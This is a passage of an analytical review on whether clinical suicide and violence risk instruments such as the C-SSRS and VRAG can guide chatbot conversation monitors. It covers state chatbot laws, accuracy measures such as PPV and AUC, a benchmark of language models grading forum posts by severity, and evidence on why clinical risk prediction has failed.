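# Clinical Suicide and Violence Risk Instruments as Monitors of Long AI Conversations

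## The instruments, the monitors and the measures of accuracy

Clinicians use risk assessment instruments, which are fixed sets of items with rules for rating them, to judge how likely a person is to attempt suicide or become violent. Emergency departments use them at intake, and review boards consult them before releasing a violent offender. Conversation monitors, a newer tool, are programs that read a chatbot conversation as it happens and can trigger responses ranging from displaying a help-line number to sending a report to the police. A monitor's operator must find a few people in danger among a very large number who are not, and researchers have spent decades measuring how well the clinical instruments do this. That raises the question of whether the instruments can guide the monitors, and for which decisions.

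The question has become practical because people confide in chatbots. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts before her death but kept them from her therapist, parents and best friend. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reports an estimate by OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, that over a million users a week have conversations that point towards suicide. Violence comes up too, and Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) reports that between July and September 2026 OpenAI referred over 200 cases to the police.

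California, Oregon and Washington have passed laws that require self-harm protocols for companion chatbots, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026). California's SB 243, the first broad state law on these chatbots, has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect in January 2027. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with such laws by the middle of 2026, though its list names eleven. In Canada, Bill C-34 would require crisis protocols for violence as well as for suicide and self-harm, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

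The California statute, as reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". It names no method, but a clinical scale is the obvious candidate. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's list of what the reports must contain includes the operator's protocols and the number of crisis referrals it issued, but not how many of those referrals went to people who needed one.

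### Three families of instrument

Screening scales are the simplest family of instruments, and the best-known for suicide is the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, or C-SSRS. The Columbia Lighthouse Project, which distributes and promotes the scale, reports in *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool* that three American universities developed it for a 2007 study of depressed adolescents, and that in 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration made it the standard measure of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in clinical trials. *Resilience and its association with hopelessness, depression, loneliness, post-traumatic stress disorder* (Ndetei, Mutiso and colleagues, 2025) describes the four parts of the full version, which cover how severe the thoughts are, how intense they are (how often they come, how long they last and how far the person can control them), what the person has done, and how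 much physical harm any attempt caused or could have caused.

Busy settings use a six-item screener. The first five items cover suicidal thoughts of increasing severity, and the sixth covers behaviour. The table paraphrases the items and gives the risk bands from the scale's general guidelines, as reported by Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues (2022) in *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version*.

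| Item | What a "yes" means | Period | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wished to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up | Past month | Low |
| 2 | Had thoughts of killing themselves, with no further detail | Past month | Low |
| 3 | Thought about how they might do it | Past month | Moderate |
| 4 | Had some intention of acting on the thoughts | Past month | High |
| 5 | Worked out a plan, at least in part, and intends to carry it out | Past month | High |
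| 6 | Did something, started to or prepared to, to end their life | Past three months | High |

The most serious item answered "yes" sets the risk band. People answer at most six questions, and some answer only two. The Idaho State Police's printed form, *Columbia Suicide Assessment*, splits the behaviour item into whether the behaviour has ever happened and, if so, whether it happened within the past three months.

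The Columbia Lighthouse Project lets each organisation set its own thresholds for action, and clinicians who can see the score often base their decisions on other grounds. At the psychiatric emergency department in Stockholm that Bjureberg and colleagues studied, staff immediately admitted 28% of low-band patients and 51% of high-band patients to hospital.

An actuarial instrument determines risk by a set formula instead of the assessor's judgement. The assessor rates the items, combines the scores using the formula and reads a probability from a table. The standard example for violence is the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG). Its developers followed 618 violent offenders with mental disorders, all men from a single mental health centre in Penetanguishene, Canada, for an average of 6.8 years after discharge. They kept the facts that best separated those who committed new violence from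 those who did not, and weighted each fact by how well it did so. *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide* (Rossegger, Endrass et al., 2014) gives the resulting table, which has nine bins of scores, each with a probability of a new violent offence, from 0% in the lowest bin to 100% in the highest.

*Discrimination and Calibration Properties of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised* (Wirove, Olver and Haag, 2022) lists the twelve items of the guide's current revision. Age at the time of the offence contributes from −7 to +2 points, earlier admissions to correctional institutions from −2 to +6, and living with both parents until 16 from −2 to +2. The other items cover areas such as school problems, alcohol and drugs, criminal history and earlier failures on conditional release. Total scores range from −34 to +46. An assessor with a detailed enough file can score every item without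 meeting the person. The items are static, so a person's current thoughts and threats don't change the score.

In structured professional judgement, a trained assessor rates a fixed set of items and then makes a final judgement of risk without using a formula to turn the ratings into a score. The HCR-20, the best-known instrument of this kind for violence, has twenty items on a person's history, present clinical state and future circumstances.

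Clinicians and researchers built and tested all of these instruments under conditions that a chat service lacks. One is a trained assessor. The Stockholm staff took a 90-minute course, repeated several times, and could call on a specially trained nurse. In a Zurich test of the VRAG, two psychologists did the scoring. This condition is perhaps the easiest to relax, since the Columbia Lighthouse Project holds that anyone can ask its questions without mental health training, and the 1,972 young people whom Ndetei and colleagues surveyed in Nairobi read the questions for themselves. Those young people still answered the questions, whereas a monitor usually has only what a user chose to type. A user who doesn't mention a plan has not answered "no" to item 5.

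The population also matters. The Stockholm patients had come to a psychiatric emergency department and the VRAG's subjects had already committed serious violence, whereas a chatbot's users include nearly anyone. The time horizons differ too. Researchers checked the C-SSRS screener against deaths within a week, a month and a year, and the VRAG against offences over about seven years, but a monitor may have to act before the next reply.

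### How a conversation monitor works

Companies publish outlines of their monitors but few details. The steps below combine what OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, have described, and either company may run them in a different order.

1. A fast classifier scans the conversation. Anthropic describes its own as a small AI model that looks for moments when a user might need support. It casts a wide net: fiction about suicide triggers it, and so, under Anthropic's published protocol, does a request for advice on helping somebody else in distress.

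2. A slower language model checks the context. It can compare the conversation with a written policy, and that policy could in principle be a clinical scale. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced policies in this form for gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that turns written rules into a classifier. Some risks show only across several chats, so OpenAI also has a model write "safety summaries", short factual notes on earlier warning signs that it keeps for a limited time, as OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains.

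3. The response changes. The chatbot may try to calm the situation or withhold dangerous details, or a banner may appear with a help line. For violence there is now a harder option: OpenAI said in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone appears to fixate on violence, and that it might pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

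4. A person reviews the case. In OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers read the flagged exchange alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, close the account or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, which uses "structured criteria" to assess the level of risk. OpenAI does not list the criteria there. Nor is it clear how much reviewers can get through: Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material.

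5. Someone outside the company hears about it. An adult can nominate a "trusted contact", who has to accept the role. If the automated system detects a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this contact, and OpenAI has a small team review the situation before any message goes out. The company aims to finish that review within an hour and sends no transcript, IT Brief New Zealand reported. Parents with linked accounts may get alerts about a teenager, although Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered a report that those alerts had failed. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. It treated self-harm differently in September 2025, when it told Axios, for *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), that it did not refer such cases to law enforcement,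 for privacy reasons.

Escalation means the last two steps, which pass a conversation, or news of it, to a reviewer, a relative, a crisis service or the police. A conversation that the early software does not flag never reaches a reviewer, so the accuracy of the automated steps limits how well the later steps can work.

### Measures of accuracy

Suppose a monitor screens 1,000 people, of whom 20 go on to have the outcome it looks for. These numbers are invented.

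| | Outcome | No outcome | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 15 | 196 | 211 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 784 | 789 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the population that has the outcome in a stated period, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the monitor flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The other five are missed cases. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom the monitor does not flag, here 784 of 980, or 80%. The other 196 are false alarms, so the false-alarm rate is 20%.

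Positive predictive value (PPV) is the probability of the outcome given a flag, which is what a reviewer most wants to know. Here it is 15 of 211, about 7%. The test correctly flags about three-quarters of the people with the outcome and correctly clears about four-fifths of everyone else, but it still produces about thirteen false alarms for each correct flag because far more people don't have the outcome. Engineers usually call PPV "precision" and sensitivity "recall". OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) uses those terms and accepts some false alarms in order to get useful recall.

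The positive likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, in this case 75% over 20%, or 3.75. It is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of the outcome:

odds after a flag = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds of the outcome are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49, before the flag and 15 to 196, or roughly 1 to 13, after it. The likelihood ratio is useful because it separates what the test adds from how common the outcome already was. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same in a new population, so does the likelihood ratio, while PPV rises or falls with the base rate.

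Most instruments produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which it counts as a flag. A lower cut-off catches more cases but also raises more false alarms. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance across every possible cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the invented monitor produced only its yes-or-no flag, its AUC would be 0.775. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so an instrument with a decent AUC can still have a very low PPV when the outcome is rare.

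The AUC also doesn't measure calibration, which is whether the probabilities an instrument gives match what happens. Rossegger and colleagues tested the VRAG's calibration on 206 violent offenders in Zurich, followed for seven years. The VRAG ranked them reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.72, but its probabilities were far too high. For the top bin, the original table gave a 100% rate of new violence, while the Zurich rate was 43%, though only seven men were in that bin. For the middle bin, the rates were 35% and 15%. Violence was less common in the Zurich group overall, at 18% compared with 31% in the Canadian sample. Wirove and colleagues found that the revised VRAG also ranked well in Alberta but substantially overestimated the risk. The mismatch would probably be worse if a probability table based on offenders were applied to chatbot users.

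### What someone says and what happens next

All these measures depend on what the column headed "outcome" contains, and there are two quite different candidates.

Expressed severity is how serious a person's suicidal or violent thoughts are, as they describe them now. Outcome prediction estimates whether the person will later attempt suicide, die by suicide or commit violence. Clinicians can check a monitor's ratings of expressed severity by reading the same conversation and saying whether they agree. Checking its outcome predictions requires researchers to find out what later happened to the user. Bjureberg and colleagues could do this because they could link Sweden's national register of causes of death to hospital records, but a chatbot company normally has no comparable records.

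Of the 18,684 patients in the study, 13 died by suicide within a week of the screening. The best cut-off on the scale of suicidal thoughts was level 3, with a sensitivity of 56.5%, a specificity of 75.6% and a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. The AUC was 0.72 for deaths within a week, with a wide margin of error because there were so few deaths, and 0.62 for deaths within a year. Among the 3,776 patients who scored 3 or higher, seven died by suicide in that first week, about one in 540. Hospital care may have prevented some deaths, since staff admitted half of this group. It would still be odd to call the other 3,769 scores mistakes, because those patients had said they were thinking about how to kill themselves, and the scale recorded that.

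The C-SSRS adapts quite easily to chat when it is used to grade what people say. The 2026 study *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* tested chatbots by adapting the scale into 15 opening messages at three levels (passive thoughts, active thoughts and intent). Every simulated conversation drew a referral to help before the messages at its level ran out. The study involved no patients, so there was no outcome to predict. The VRAG can't be used this way for violence, because it estimates an outcome from a person's past and has no item for what they are saying now.

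The rules for chatbots mix the two targets. California's law refers to measuring suicidal ideation, and a state law summarised by the firm Mayer Brown (2026) requires reasonable methods of identifying "expressions" of it. Both concern expressed severity. OpenAI's test for calling the police, an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", requires a prediction, and the company applies it even where the user has not stated a target, means or time. A monitor that measures expressed severity well could still predict harm badly.

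There are three views on what to do with the instruments. The first, which *Beyond the Flag* (2026) represents for suicide, is that software should score conversations with clinical scales. The second would replace prediction with a needs-based response, which matches help to what a person says they need. It draws on the same doubts that led Britain's NICE guidelines, as Bjureberg and colleagues note, to advise against using scales to predict suicide. The third would reserve the instruments for human reviewers, who can weigh the items against the whole conversation before deciding whether to tell anyone else.

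## The case for scoring conversations with clinical scales

Clinicians already match their response to how serious a person's suicidal thoughts are. Someone who wishes they didn't exist but has no plan usually needs a proper conversation, a follow-up appointment and help with a safety plan, which is a written list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. A prompt evaluation is needed if the person has settled on a method and can get hold of it. *Beyond the Flag*, by Shreyas Krishnan, Gun Ahn and Jungjin Kim, makes the case for clinical scales at length and argues that errors in either direction do harm. Too weak a response misses the short period in which help could save a life, while one that is too strong can lead to an unwarranted involuntary evaluation or take away the one place where the person felt able to talk.

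An operator who wants to match the response to the severity of the risk needs more than a yes-or-no flag. With only a flag, the operator can treat every flagged user as an emergency, which would exhaust crisis services, or give everyone the same mild response, which would leave the people in most danger without enough help. Companies' policies for responding to the same disclosure differ considerably. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) compared the policies companies had published by February 2026. Google's policy was for Gemini to redirect the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation, while OpenAI's was for ChatGPT to respond with empathy and point the user towards professional care. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting off the conversation at that point may itself do harm.

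A clinical scale would supply the missing grades of severity in terms clinicians share. If a reviewer tells a crisis service that a user has some intention of acting but has not worked out a plan, the clinician who takes the call will know that distinction from the C-SSRS. The same clinician would have no way to interpret a score of 0.83 from a company's own software.

The last premise is that language models can apply the grades, since they can read a definition and compare a message with it. They can also do this cheaply and quickly, as the best model in *Beyond the Flag* cost about a dollar per thousand posts and took about half a second per post. If these premises hold, a monitor should grade each conversation on a clinical scale, and the operator should respond according to the grade.

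Supporters claim that the grade measures expressed severity, not that it forecasts who will die. *Beyond the Flag* states that what its labels capture "is not suicide risk". The poor record of the C-SSRS at predicting deaths therefore doesn't undermine their argument.

Separating these grades from prediction is harder than it looks, though. The same paper calls each label a proxy for how strong a response the post warrants, and it prompts the models to classify "suicide risk". If the top grade justifies an emergency response because people with that grade are more likely to die soon, the justification depends on prediction. Supporters can answer that a person who says they are about to act needs help whatever the odds, much as a doctor treats severe pain without predicting its course. That argument works well for responses that a user would welcome or could at least ignore, but less well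 for a call to a relative or the police, which can hurt the user if the grade is wrong.

A finer risk scale also helps only if it leads to better responses. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. A finer scale would do little to fix that failure.

### A test on 516 forum posts

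To test whether software can apply the grades, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim collected 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis, during one week in May 2026. Kim, a psychiatrist, defined four levels based on the C-SSRS and wrote a prompt describing them for a language model. He then labelled every post.

The researchers compared OpenAI's moderation tool with general language models from several companies, which they gave Kim's prompt. Companies use the moderation tool to flag harmful content, and it returns numerical scores for self-harm. OpenAI did not build it to grade severity, so the researchers set cut-offs by hand to turn its scores into the four levels.

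They reported most results as F1, which combines PPV and sensitivity in one number:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity ÷ (PPV + sensitivity)

F1 is high only if both PPV and sensitivity are high. The invented monitor from the previous section, with a PPV of 7% and a sensitivity of 75%, has an F1 of 0.13. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each level, so a level with few posts counts as much as a level with many. Missing a rare level has less effect on accuracy, which is the share of posts labeled correctly. A simple model that the researchers trained on word frequencies had the second-highest accuracy in the study, 0.568, although it never assigned the least common level.

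The moderation tool did well at separating the two lower levels from the two higher ones, with an F1 of 0.860 in its best version, but its macro F1 across all four levels was only 0.395. The best language model, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, reached a macro F1 of 0.562 with the clinical prompt, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two macro scores don't overlap. But on the high-low split, Haiku scored 0.836, slightly below the tool.

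The F1 score of 0.860 is less impressive than it sounds, because 335 of the 516 posts were in the two higher levels, and a rule that marked every post as high would score about 0.79. Several of the clinically prompted models scored lower than that, including GPT-4o at 0.724 and Claude Fable 5 at 0.773. The rule would be useless in practice because it would clear nobody, but F1 doesn't count people correctly cleared. F1 is therefore a poor guide to how well a monitor would work on a chat service, where nearly everyone needs clearing.

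### Which levels the software confuses

The table breaks the macro scores down by level. The tool's score for Behaviour and Haiku's for Ideation follow from the published averages.

| Level | What the post contains | Posts | Moderation tool, F1 | Claude Haiku 4.5, F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Indicator | A mention of suicide with no sign that the writer is at risk, such as worry about a friend | 127 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
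| Ideation | Hopelessness or a wish not to exist, without a plan | 54 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Behaviour | Active thoughts of suicide, with a possible method, access to means or urgency | 123 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Attempt | A past or imminent attempt, a goodbye or an immediate plan | 212 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Clinical prompting helped most at the bottom of the scale. Haiku was much better than the moderation tool at recognizing writers who were worried about someone else or sharing a help line. This is probably the most useful result for a monitor, because these writers would otherwise cause false alarms.

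The tool's main fault was rating posts too high. It put 69 of the 123 Behaviour posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts at the top level. A reviewer working from its grades would find people who had thought about a method, and some who had no plan at all, grouped with people who were saying goodbye.

Language models made a different mistake, grading many of the most serious posts too low. In one test, researchers told Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the higher level whenever it was unsure between two, but it still assigned the top level, Attempt, to only 94 of the 212 posts that belonged there.

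Ideation was the hardest level for every method to identify, and the best score was 0.324. Few examples fell into this level, which makes its scores unstable, but the researchers also think the text alone may not be enough to tell where general distress ends and passive suicidal thinking begins. More powerful models didn't help. Claude Fable 5 cost about seven times as much to run as Haiku but had a lower macro F1, at 0.520. Asking Haiku to reason step by step before answering lowered its score to 0.435.

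Haiku gave 59% of posts the right level and was within one level on 89%. Errors of one level still matter, because the argument for grading is that the response should change from one level to the next. By Kim's definitions, Ideation calls for safety planning and a scheduled follow-up, while Behaviour calls for prompt evaluation and perhaps a higher level of care, so confusing the two sends somebody to the wrong kind of help. Haiku was wrong by two levels or more on the remaining 11%, about 58 posts, compared with about 75 posts for the moderation tool.

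Other tests have found a similar pattern. *Evaluating LLM Reasoning for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (Patil, Tao and Gedhu, 2025) tested six models on grading posts on seven levels and found that most mistakes were between neighbouring levels. *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an older collection of 500 Reddit users whom psychiatrists had sorted into five levels. Six general-purpose models had F1 scores of 0.73 to 0.82 for separating risk from no risk, but their macro F1 across the levels was only 0.43 to 0.57. Six models specialized for medicine or mental health did worse, at 0.22 to 0.34, and tended to underestimate severity.

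Models can therefore rank posts roughly by severity, and the grades they assign are usually close to the psychiatrist's. They are not yet reliable enough to base decisions about a user on the exact grade.

The case for clinical scales so far applies only to suicide, because none of these tests graded violent talk by severity. Xiong and colleagues did ask the models to identify types of crisis, but most of the models often classified violent thoughts as no crisis.

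### How far the benchmark carries over to chatbots

A post on r/SuicideWatch is a self-contained piece of writing, and the researchers excluded any that were too short to judge. A chat can run for hours, with the important remark buried in the middle, and tests on whole conversations are separate evidence.

The forum also contains no ordinary talk, and even posts at the lowest level are about suicide, so the benchmark can't be used to measure how often a monitor would flag a user who was writing a novel or complaining about work. The researchers also looked for posts at under-represented levels, and they warn against using the proportion of posts at each level to estimate how many alerts a real service would produce. They are building a second collection that includes everyday posts.

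They tested prompted models and the moderation tool on 405 single sentences written by a clinician, 180 of which made no reference to suicide. The models scored between 0.84 and 0.93 on the high-low split, and the moderation tool scored between 0.40 and 0.43. This is encouraging, but the sentences were easy. The harmless ones included "My shoes are tied", and the researchers had dropped another 45 that the clinician wrote to be ambiguous.

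A more serious problem is that Kim wrote the definitions, the prompt and the labels, so a model that follows his prompt has an advantage in matching his judgement. He wrote the prompt before labelling any posts, so he could not fit it to the labels, but the two are still not independent. Two other psychiatrists checked 20 of the posts using his definitions. Each pair of raters disagreed on only two or three posts, and never by more than one level. This suggests that other clinicians can use the definitions, but Kim alone rated the other 496 posts.

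The comparison between the moderation tool and Claude Haiku also changed both the system and its instructions, so the gap between 0.395 and 0.562 doesn't isolate the value of clinical wording. The researchers say the missing test is to give the same language models a bare prompt that names the instrument but defines nothing. That test would take one more run over the same posts.

Kim's four levels also differ from the C-SSRS. The screener counts thoughts about a method as suicidal thoughts, while Kim's scheme puts them under Behaviour. The screener asks whether suicidal behaviour happened in the past three months, but Kim's top level can include an attempt from any time. These changes may be sensible for grading posts, but they mean that evidence for the C-SSRS is not automatically evidence for Kim's scheme.

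The researchers did not know what happened to any of the writers, which fits their claim to measure only expressed severity. Two of the three researchers were affiliated with a company, Wondi AI, during the work, although the software they tested came from other developers.

### What the laws require

Supporters can cite the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which requires operators to use "evidence-based" methods for "measuring" suicidal ideation, but its wording gives them limited help. Section 22603(d) states this duty in one sentence and defines neither term. The duty appears among the rules for annual reports, but those reports have no place for a measurement of severity.

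Epstein Becker Green reads the sentence as part of the protocol on what a chatbot may say about suicide, which operators must include in the reports. But the sentence may be left over from an earlier version of the bill. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, that version would have made operators report how often they detected suicidal ideation and submit to independent audits. The final law requires neither. A duty to measure would have made more sense alongside the requirement to report a count.

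A separate part of the law sets the duty to respond, which does not vary with severity. An operator must have a protocol that refers users to a crisis service "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". A wish not to wake up and an immediate plan therefore require the same referral, and an operator could satisfy this part of the law with the kind of yes-or-no flag that supporters of clinical scales criticize. *Beyond the Flag* overstates the law by presenting the distinction between passive distress and active planning as a compliance requirement.

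The law gives companies a practical reason to choose a known scale. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A company defending its methods in court would probably rather point to the C-SSRS than to a score it invented.

Other states have followed with looser wording. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) says both states require "evidence-based or reasonable methods", so something much simpler than a clinical scale could qualify. The Washington State Legislature also lists responding to "emotional crisis" among its aims, which is broader than anything the C-SSRS grades. Under the state law that Mayer Brown summarizes, operators must publish details of their protocols, including crisis referrals, so outsiders will at least be able to see which methods companies chose.

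Nearly a dozen states give chatbot operators some duty to detect suicidal users, according to Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum. Several require evidence-based methods, while Connecticut requires "clinical best practices and expertise" in how the operator responds. None of the laws sets a threshold for ending a conversation.

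Hanson's main objection is that these laws require something that doesn't exist. The Forum knows of no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated method for predicting a person's intent to harm themselves outside strict clinical settings. Supporters can reply that California's law refers to measuring suicidal ideation rather than predicting intent, and that clinicians have used the C-SSRS to measure ideation for years.

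The reply doesn't answer Hanson's other point, which is about measurement. Language models respond fairly well when a user states an intention outright but are inconsistent with passive or ambiguous remarks. In one test, a user wrote of wondering about death without thinking of how or when, and the chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. The weak Ideation scores in *Beyond the Flag* suggest the same weakness. Even when a scale has been validated, the software that fills it in needs its own validation. To show that a monitor measures suicidal ideation, researchers would have to compare its grades with what the same users say when somebody asks them about it, and the forum benchmarks don't allow that comparison.

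### Asking users instead of inferring

An operator could screen users before they chat instead of silently grading their conversations. It could give everyone the C-SSRS screener or the PHQ-9, a nine-question form about symptoms of depression over the past two weeks. The PHQ-9 is less suitable because only its last question concerns thoughts of death or self-harm, so someone who isn't suicidal can get a high total from poor sleep, low energy and other symptoms.

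Screening would be closer to how researchers have tested these instruments. The user would know about the assessment, and the operator could also ask about earlier attempts. Saltz and Leibowicz describe past behaviour as the strongest predictor of suicide and note that most AI systems have no access to it. Hanson worries that Oregon's law, which covers suicidal intent, will force companies to infer a user's state of mind from indirect signals, but with the screener's two items on intent, the operator could ask the user directly.

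A questionnaire at the start has weaknesses too. People can move towards a crisis and back within a single conversation, as Saltz and Leibowicz point out, so an answer from the beginning may be out of date an hour later. Researchers in other settings have tried to solve this by repeating short surveys through the day, but Hanson notes that people's willingness to keep answering varies a good deal with the study's design and population. Some users would also hide their thoughts because they fear involuntary hospital treatment. Most people open a chatbot for something unrelated, so they would probably click through the form carelessly.

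The chatbot could ask only when something in the conversation calls for it. One model from crisis work is QPR ("question, persuade, refer"), which trains members of the public to ask a person directly about suicide and then guide them to help. One participant in the consultation that Saltz and Leibowicz ran suggested that chatbots might do the same. *VERA-MH* (2026), a rubric for judging how chatbots handle users at risk, gives its best rating for clear, direct questions that confirm whether someone is having suicidal thoughts. It rates a chatbot lower for repeating its safety questions or asking them rigidly, and lowest for leaving an ambiguous remark unexplored or steering the user towards saying no.

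This arrangement fits the benchmark results better than silent scoring does. Software is fairly good at detecting that a message may be serious but poor at telling distress from passive suicidal thinking, and asking the user can clarify which it is. The monitor would trigger the questions, and the user's answers would determine the grade. Researchers could then compare the software's silent grade with the answers the same user gave a moment later.

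## The case against: suicide prediction has failed in the clinic

Some of the most prominent suicide researchers think clinicians should stop sorting patients by predicted risk. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), whose group includes Greg Carter, Nav Kapur and Keith Hawton, set out this view in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*. The Australian psychiatrist Matthew Large has reached similar conclusions. They argue that researchers have tried for fifty years to identify the patients who will die, with trained staff asking the questions and access to full medical records. Yet most patients labelled high risk survive, and many of those who die were labelled low risk. These researchers therefore think clinicians should base care on each patient's needs.

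If this argument is right, a monitor that tries to forecast suicide is at a disadvantage, because it usually knows less about a user than a psychiatric nurse knows about a patient. It is less clear how far the argument applies to a monitor that only grades the severity of what a user expresses.

### What the English guideline tells clinicians

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes clinical guidelines for England. Its guideline *Self-harm* (NG225, 2022) says "Do not use risk assessment tools and scales to predict future suicide". It also rules out using them to predict repeated self-harm or to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. The guideline applies the same bans to sorting people into low, medium and high risk. It recommends that staff focus instead on the person's needs and on how to keep them safe, immediately and in the long term.

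The committee gave its reasons in NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022). It knew of treatments that services offered only to people labelled high-risk, and it thought scales gave services a way to withhold care from everyone else. It also worried that a label makes risk look fixed and leads staff to miss new dangers.

Little research supported this. The review looked for studies that compared patients whom staff had assessed for risk with patients they had not, and found none. The two studies it included compared assessments by different professionals, and NICE acknowledges that these studies didn't meet its criteria. The committee relied mainly on experience and decided against recommending further research on the question.

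Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, object that the review left out a large body of research on how accurately the tools predict, and that nobody has tested whether scales lead to more refusals of care than ordinary clinical practice does. They also call it poor practice that NHS England extended the advice to all mental health practitioners in 2025 without a new evidence review, when NG225 covers only people who have self-harmed. Fazel helped develop a set of competing prediction tools, as the article declares.

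The committee's claims about harm may be right, but they remain untested, so the criticism of them is fair. It is a weaker defence of prediction, because most of the accuracy research the review left out is unfavourable. Even Seyedsalehi and Fazel want researchers to validate tools and measure their effect on patients before clinics adopt them.

### How well the scales have sorted patients

*Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 37 studies covering 315,309 people, of whom 3,114 died by suicide. Each study divided psychiatric patients, or people who had harmed themselves, into high-risk and lower-risk groups and followed them for an average of about five years. In the high-risk groups 5.5% died by suicide, compared with 0.9% in the lower-risk groups, so about 95% of high-risk patients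 did not die by suicide. Sensitivity was 56%, so nearly half of the suicides were in the lower-risk groups.

The odds of suicide among people labelled high-risk ranged from almost the same as other people's in one study to 37 times as high in another. Some weaker results also appeared to have gone unpublished, and correcting for this cut the pooled odds ratio from 4.8 to 3.2. Studies published after 2000 did no better than earlier ones. Combining many risk factors predicted suicide about as well as using a single factor such as past self-harm or hopelessness.

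At the request of a Swedish government agency, Runeson, Odeberg and colleagues (2017) conducted a stricter review, *Instruments for the assessment of suicide risk*. They discarded 14 of 35 studies for a high risk of bias and used the rest to evaluate 15 instruments. No instrument met their requirement of a sensitivity above 80% and a specificity above 50%. The Beck Hopelessness Scale had a sensitivity of 89% for suicide but a specificity of only 42%. SAD PERSONS, a ten-item checklist, had a specificity of 97% for suicide attempts but identified only 15% of the people who made one. PPV for suicide was mostly between 1% and 13%.

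Two instruments came close. One version of the Scale for Suicide Ideation had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 78%, and the PHQ-9's single question about suicide had 80% and 70%. These figures are based on 30 and 46 suicides, respectively, so the true sensitivities could be well below 80%. For some instruments, the failure to pass partly reflects a shortage of data. The C-SSRS had only one eligible study, of 124 adolescents, which was too little evidence to judge it.

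Scales are hard to compare across studies because the patients differ. *Accuracy of risk scales for predicting repeat self-harm and suicide* (Steeg, Quinlivan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by applying four scales to the same 4,000 hospital visits for self-harm in England. The study had mortality data for 3,962 of the visits, 18 of which were followed by suicide within six months. In the table, a flag means a moderate or high rating, and the percentages are calculated from the published counts.

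| Scale | Suicides flagged | Share of suicides flagged | Share of all visits flagged | PPV for suicide |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Manchester Self-Harm Rule | 16 of 18 | 89% | 89% | 0.5% |
| ReACT Self-Harm Rule | 14 of 18 | 78% | 82% | 0.4% |
| SAD PERSONS | 6 of 18 | 33% | 30% | 0.5% |
| Modified SAD PERSONS | 3 of 18 | 17% | 10% | 0.7% |

The Manchester rule flagged 89% of all visits, so its 89% sensitivity is about what flagging visits at random at that rate would achieve. With only 18 deaths, the small differences between the scales mean very little.

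The Manchester and ReACT rules did better at predicting repeat self-harm, which followed 28% of visits. Each had an AUC of 0.71. Both versions of SAD PERSONS performed no better than chance. These results may slightly understate the accuracy of SAD PERSONS, because the researchers rebuilt the scores from routine records and only 2% of visits had data on all ten items. But Steeg and colleagues also describe a smaller study of 483 patients in which clinicians completed the scales themselves, and the scales still predicted repeat self-harm less well than clinicians' or patients' own ratings of the risk.

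### What machine learning added
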